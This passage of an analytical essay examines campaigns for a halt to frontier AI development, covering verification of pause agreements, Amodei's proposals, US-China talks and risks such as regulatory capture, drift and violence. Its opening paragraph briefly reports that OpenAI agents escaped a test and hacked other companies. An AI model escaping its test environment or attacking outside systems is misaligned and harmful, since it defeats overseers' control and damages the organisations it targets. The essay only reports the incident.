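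Evidence from the same month, however, suggests that a sufficiently alarming event can make a company stop for a short time without any verification. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked other companies, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not wait for confirmation that its competitors had paused too. A long halt would be a far greater sacrifice, and nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI would accept one alone.

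### Amodei's proposals

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. He called this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

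In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can probably build it safely. Verification could address only the first, so Amodei would still have two reasons to continue even if inspectors could guarantee that China had stopped. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so ControlAI's diagnosis fits him well on this point. He mainly lacks the willingness to halt, and a better argument about the danger might change that.

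Amodei does support a slowdown, but he lacks some of the tools for it. He outlined legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough for it to take reasonable precautions without waiting for China. That fits the idea that modest limits need less verification than a halt.

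### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in 2026 and published little about what they agreed. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about guardrails in the spring and signed nothing. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held a first dialogue on AI before the two leaders' September summit in Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

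The summit produced a channel for communicating about AI safety and an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two sides also planned another round of talks for November. According to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), China spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, which concerns what people do with AI more than how capable it may become. The US trade representative reported "no specific new AI developments", and Trump intended to leave regulation unchanged, according to Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

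In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US had tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

A lack of political will seems to have been the main obstacle in these talks. None of these reports describes a proposed limit on development that failed because nobody could verify it. The two governments could have exchanged lists of their largest data centres, which satellites can partly confirm, but they don't appear to have done so. A hotline requires no inspections. Officials may have avoided proposing a limit because they assumed the other side would evade it, in which case weak verification held them back before the talks began. Only the negotiators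 would know, and Trump's public opposition to new regulation at home is a simpler explanation.

### How soon inspectors could start

Verification methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. Three of these, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, have precedents and need relatively little preparation. Embedded evaluators could also start quickly. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September and reported in November that the company had begun working with some, so a willing company needed about two months, though a government suspicious of foreigners would take longer.

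It is unclear how likely these methods are to expose a secret project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the three has a 30% chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is enough for a government that insists on a 50% chance of detection. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If all three methods tended to fail in the same cases, the chance would be closer to 30%.

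The other three methods use equipment. Inspectors could intercept the data passing between chips, measure a data centre's power use and compare it with the declared work, or rely on security features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Some devices could go onto existing chips, but both countries would have to design, test and trust them first. Security features inside chips might require owners to replace the insecure chips they already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that such methods are feasible in principle but that some are more developed than others.

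There are few firm dates for when verification could be ready, but a reasonable guess is that staff-based checks and declared inspections would take months to set up, and equipment that two hostile governments would both trust would take several years. Nuclear test verification took even longer. Scientists began designing a worldwide network to detect underground tests in 1976, twenty years before the test ban treaty was ready to sign.

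Verification is delayed mostly because the proposed methods still have to be built and tested, not because ideas are lacking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds many of the same measures in several of them. Some of the building and testing has to happen in sequence, so Scher and Thiergart want it to begin early. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns, however, that publishing verification methods could also help people evade them.

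Governments could sign a treaty before the better equipment is ready. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes one that would use the measures available now and adapt as research improves. Developers using more than a set amount of computation would face audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable. The US and China would both have to join. Like the negotiators of 1963, they could begin with what they can check. Small hidden sites would remain a danger until the equipment arrived.

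## How a movement for a halt could go wrong

Even with good inspection methods, public pressure for a halt might not produce one. Companies could use the pressure to get rules that protect them, or supporters could come to want other things. The movement could also become tied to one political party, fall out with its natural allies, or be discredited by someone's violence.

### Rules that suit the companies

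The first worry comes from a private group chat, and a reader called TsviBT passed it on in the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. It is that campaigners for a halt are gathering a great deal of political will but aren't very skilled politicians, so more skilled ones will probably take control of it and use it for their own ends. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railroads, and which the railroads arguably came to use against their competitors. In 1935, for instance, Congress extended the commission's powers to trucking, and most new trucking firms then needed its permission to carry freight between states.

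In the AI version, the leading companies set up an industry self-regulation body and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. The panel forbids everyone else's work but lets the leading companies continue under an exemption for safety research, so they keep building dangerous systems with fewer rivals.

Big companies could capture a halt because most designs leave somebody with discretion. PauseAI's treaty proposal has an agency that approves large training runs, and ControlAI wants a licensing system. Big companies have the staff to deal with either. MIRI's draft treaty would be harder to capture when it comes to the largest training runs, since nobody could exceed its limit on computation and any exemption would have to appear publicly in the treaty.

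Another reader answered that the railroad case is about the takeover of a regulator. It is an argument against having a regulator, whether marchers or civil servants asked for one. Anyone who found it decisive would have to argue that unregulated competition between AI companies is safer. TsviBT replied that the danger might still differ in degree, and that someone in the chat preferred private diplomacy because it gives outsiders less to take over. But the companies are strongest when access is private, as the record of British ministers' meetings shows.

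The readers also disagreed about whether a captured halt would be worse than none. One thought it would at least reduce racing. TsviBT thought it might leave the surviving companies more powerful, or China alone in the lead, and so make good rules harder to get later. TsviBT still supports campaigning for a halt, and offered the argument to help find weak points in the plan.

Politicians could also respond to the movement's pressure with laws that do little, even if nobody is trying to capture the movement. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that plenty of AI policy satisfies the demand for regulation without making AI much safer. The less closely supporters' demands are tied to a particular law, the more easily a politician can offer them the wrong one. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a similar fear of "safetywashing", in which safety advocates'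 work makes companies look responsible while they go on building more powerful models. Pressure seems more likely to be wasted this way than through a full takeover, because a weak law with a reassuring name is enough.

Da Rui accepted that PauseAI has to show its plan is robust, and said it was relying partly on members who expect tricks from the industry. As an example, a director of PauseAI Australia described a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would take account of a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. When the director raised it at a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could exploit it, and gave examples from greenwashing. That is encouraging, but a loophole in a treaty that company lawyers had helped to write would be much harder to spot.

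### Supporters with other grievances

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can attract enough people for a mass movement, because they have not caught on as a political platform despite plenty of publicity. He therefore expects organisers to recruit people who are worried about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those issues are easier to campaign on, so they may replace loss of control as the movement's main concern.

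PauseAI already has many such members. An Australian volunteer, another founding director of the chapter there, guessed that they make up about half of those who join, though the chapter is fairly small. The director called the danger of becoming "simply" an anti-AI group real, and said the chapter focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. When somebody brings up data centres, it tries to stick to the facts and return to extinction.

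The British chapter may be less strict. A prospective donor who attended the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. They had noticed the same omission in campaigns to contact MPs. They also disputed da Rui and Fournes's account of the assembly afterwards, in which people with other concerns came round to supporting a pause. The attendee remembered people sitting at tables of about eight and listing their worries, and nobody changing their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

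Organisers have a reason to talk about harms other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100.

Warnings of extinction that do badly on average in a trial could still move a few people to do a great deal. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She helped to organise the emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. His resignation also brought PauseAI's British campaign its surge of sign-ups. So warnings of extinction can recruit people when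 the news makes the danger vivid.

In November 2026, nearly all the American votes on data centres went against the industry, which shows how large the other grievances are. A movement for a halt would love to have those voters, but they could get everything they voted for without a halt. A town that rejects a data centre may only send it to another town, and even a national ban on new ones would leave companies with the chips they have and with algorithms that improve every year. A campaign that joined these voters would gain supporters but might then struggle to explain why a victory over data centres wasn't enough. ControlAI avoids this problem by not supporting moratoriums on data centres, but as a result it gets little of these voters' energy.

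Leicht also expects drift because useful demands go out of date. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations, would now be asking for something unworkable, and supporters tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. PauseAI has already dropped GPT-4 from its treaty proposal, which was probably easy because its supporters march for a pause and few of them care about the details. Leicht concedes that the campaign for Britain to leave the EU united people with very different motives behind one demand. Leicht says AI safety has no goal that ambitious, but a worldwide pause surely is one.

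Leicht's argument that progress is hard to measure is more convincing. Road safety campaigners can see whether deaths are falling and use that to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. PauseAI can count marchers and emails, but those would also rise if the movement were drifting from its goal.

Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each represent one set of people, such as artists or young people, and mentions Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child abuse images. Such groups would drift less, since their members get what they joined for. They also wouldn't ask for a halt. Da Rui and Fournes reply that public concern is rising whether or not anybody organises it, and that without a movement like theirs it will find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets". October's national walkout, which PauseAI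 did not organise, supports their first claim.

### Parties and the press

If a halt became one party's cause, the United States would struggle to ratify a treaty, which needs the votes of 67 senators. As of September 2026, that had not happened. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, reported that neither party was willing to use the public's distrust of AI companies in the midterms, although large majorities of both parties' voters wanted them to. Four days later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who are both on the left, announced their bill. The new governor of Texas, who campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres, is also a Democrat. Republicans may therefore start to see restrictions on AI as something Democrats want.

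The groups themselves have worked with people on both the left and the right. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Its other supporters include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. In Britain, MPs from the Labour left and the Conservative right sponsored the amendment that ControlAI helped to write. PauseAI's conference in Brussels had panellists from four political families. A coalition like this will be harder to hold together when it must support or oppose a particular party's bill.

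Opponents have also called the protests fake. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks when describing demonstrations in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. Leicht had predicted attacks of this kind. Politicians don't need the votes of a few thousand marchers, but they may take a march as a sign that many more people feel the same way. If they learn that donors paid to bring the marchers together, they will stop seeing it as a sign of wider support, and might dismiss genuine opinion too. Leicht thinks that 99 senators voted in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws because the opposition to the ban looked authentic. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn were prominent in that opposition, and PauseAI played only a small part.

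PauseAI can answer the charge that its support is manufactured by pointing to its budget, since hardly anyone would try to fake an international movement for under $200,000 a year. ControlAI would find the charge harder to answer, because critics will say it bought its support if it ever spends $16 million a year on advertising. The best defence is independent polling, such as Gallup's.

### Criticising people who work at AI companies

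The movement's sharpest internal quarrel is about how to treat people who work at AI companies or cooperate with those who do. PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, publicly criticises such people by name. Its staff say that people who advance AI's capabilities are personally doing wrong, and that someone who announces a job at an AI company otherwise hears almost nothing but praise. Its leader, Holly Elmore, has argued that politeness is too easy to ignore in an emergency, that angry confrontation can start to change someone's mind, and that it brings in donations and recruits. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* describes Elmore giving up a job and a community in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many AI safety workers come from, to campaign for a pause.

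In 2026 PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes the main reason, which is that PauseAI is willing to condemn harmful actions but not people's character, and considers attacks on character inconsistent with its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI also has a practical reason to avoid such attacks. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they can't stop. Some of PauseAI's own staff used to work in the industry.

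Many readers who commented on the email disliked PauseAI US's manner but thought PauseAI had given a bad reason for the break. Several found it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. If a company's leader breaks promises about safety, the public needs to know whether to trust the next promise. One reader suggested that organisations publish what people have done and let individuals draw conclusions about character. PauseAI could then keep most of its rule without calling criticism violent.

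The evidence on which approach works is anecdotal. One supporter had been reluctant to join PauseAI in Britain because they assumed it approved of the American group's methods. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, found much of them appealing and considered donating. A third wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund would not support advocacy, or anything close to a call for violence, even in a joke. Insiders have been very useful to the campaign, as Coxon's resignation showed, which is a reason to make it easy for them to leave their companies. Harsh criticism may push some of them to leave sooner, but nobody seems to have checked.

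### Violence

On 10 April 2026 someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was probably motivated by fear that AI will cause human extinction, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026). A few days earlier, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data centre, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

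The attack drew reporters to PauseAI and to Stop AI, a different group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. Stop AI had earlier accused one of its members of assaulting another over access to the group's money, in a statement included in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. An alleged threat by the same man had led OpenAI to lock down its offices. Stop AI said he had betrayed its commitment to nonviolence.

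The suspect in the Altman case had a slight connection to PauseAI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. They banned him after the attack.

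The movement's message could lead someone to violence, because a person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may think a petition is too mild a response. Similarly, one commenter on the dispute with PauseAI US said that listeners may decide campaigners don't really believe in the danger if they ask only for a debate. PauseAI therefore has to persuade people both that the threat is extreme and that violence would be wrong and useless. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* has marchers promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, because violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

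An organised movement might also prevent some violence by giving frightened people something else to do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of experts raising the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn anxiety into political action. But the suspect had been on PauseAI's server for two years, so contact with a peaceful movement was evidently not enough.

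If violence does happen, it may damage peaceful groups less than they fear. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether another faction in the movement was radical. People supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property, but radical aims did not have this effect. The moderates seemed less extreme compared with people who used such tactics, and participants identified with them more.

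The survey respondents had just read a description that kept the two factions apart, but real audiences often can't distinguish them. Leicht accepts that a radical group can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, and doubts that it would in AI safety. Press coverage in April supports this doubt, since reporters grouped PauseAI and Stop AI together, partly because of their names. Wasow's study of 1968 found that violent protests moved white voters away from the protesters' side, which suggests that a whole electorate may react differently from participants in an experiment.

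Who benefits from a radical faction also depends on who counts as moderate. If Stop AI is the radical faction, PauseAI may benefit. But many politicians consider a pause radical, in which case the benefit would go to people who want safety tests and transparency. PauseAI US is content with that and expects most of its good effects to come from making moderate measures more acceptable, but this is little comfort to someone who thinks only a halt will prevent extinction.

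### PauseAI's safeguards

Da Rui and Fournes list these dangers in a table, with warning signs and a response to each. They consider drift "reversible by design" but think an association with violence would be catastrophic unless PauseAI acted fast. Their rule is to dissociate publicly from anyone who advocates violence and to refuse to work with them. PauseAI had to apply the first part of this rule in April, and it responded within two days. This was a fairly easy test, because none of its organisers knew or defended the suspect.

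To prevent drift, PauseAI relies on a charter that every chapter adopts and on its power to revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. In a March 2026 document on its structure, PauseAI (2026) says that it is not against technology and does not want AI development to stop permanently. A new local group needs approval before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. Local groups also pass important press enquiries to national or international staff.

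PauseAI doesn't appear to have revoked a licence yet, so nobody knows how well revocation would work. In June 2026 it was still arranging to control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use. Without that control, a rebellious chapter could lose the name but keep its audience. The French chapter, which pays its own staff, could probably survive a break with PauseAI. Smaller departures from PauseAI's message would be harder to punish, because a chapter that only stopped mentioning extinction in speeches would not be contradicting the charter.

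The quarrel with PauseAI US came closest to a real test, and the licence did not help PauseAI. PauseAI could withdraw its endorsement, but the American group kept the name, and some readers suggested that PauseAI should change its own. Nonpartisanship has held up better so far, but the pressure to take sides is strongest in the United States, and PauseAI has done most of its work elsewhere.

These safeguards do little to prevent capture by companies or governments. PauseAI can withdraw its name from a chapter, but that power wouldn't stop a minister from calling a weak law a pause. PauseAI could denounce the law, but it would need supporters who understood its objection.
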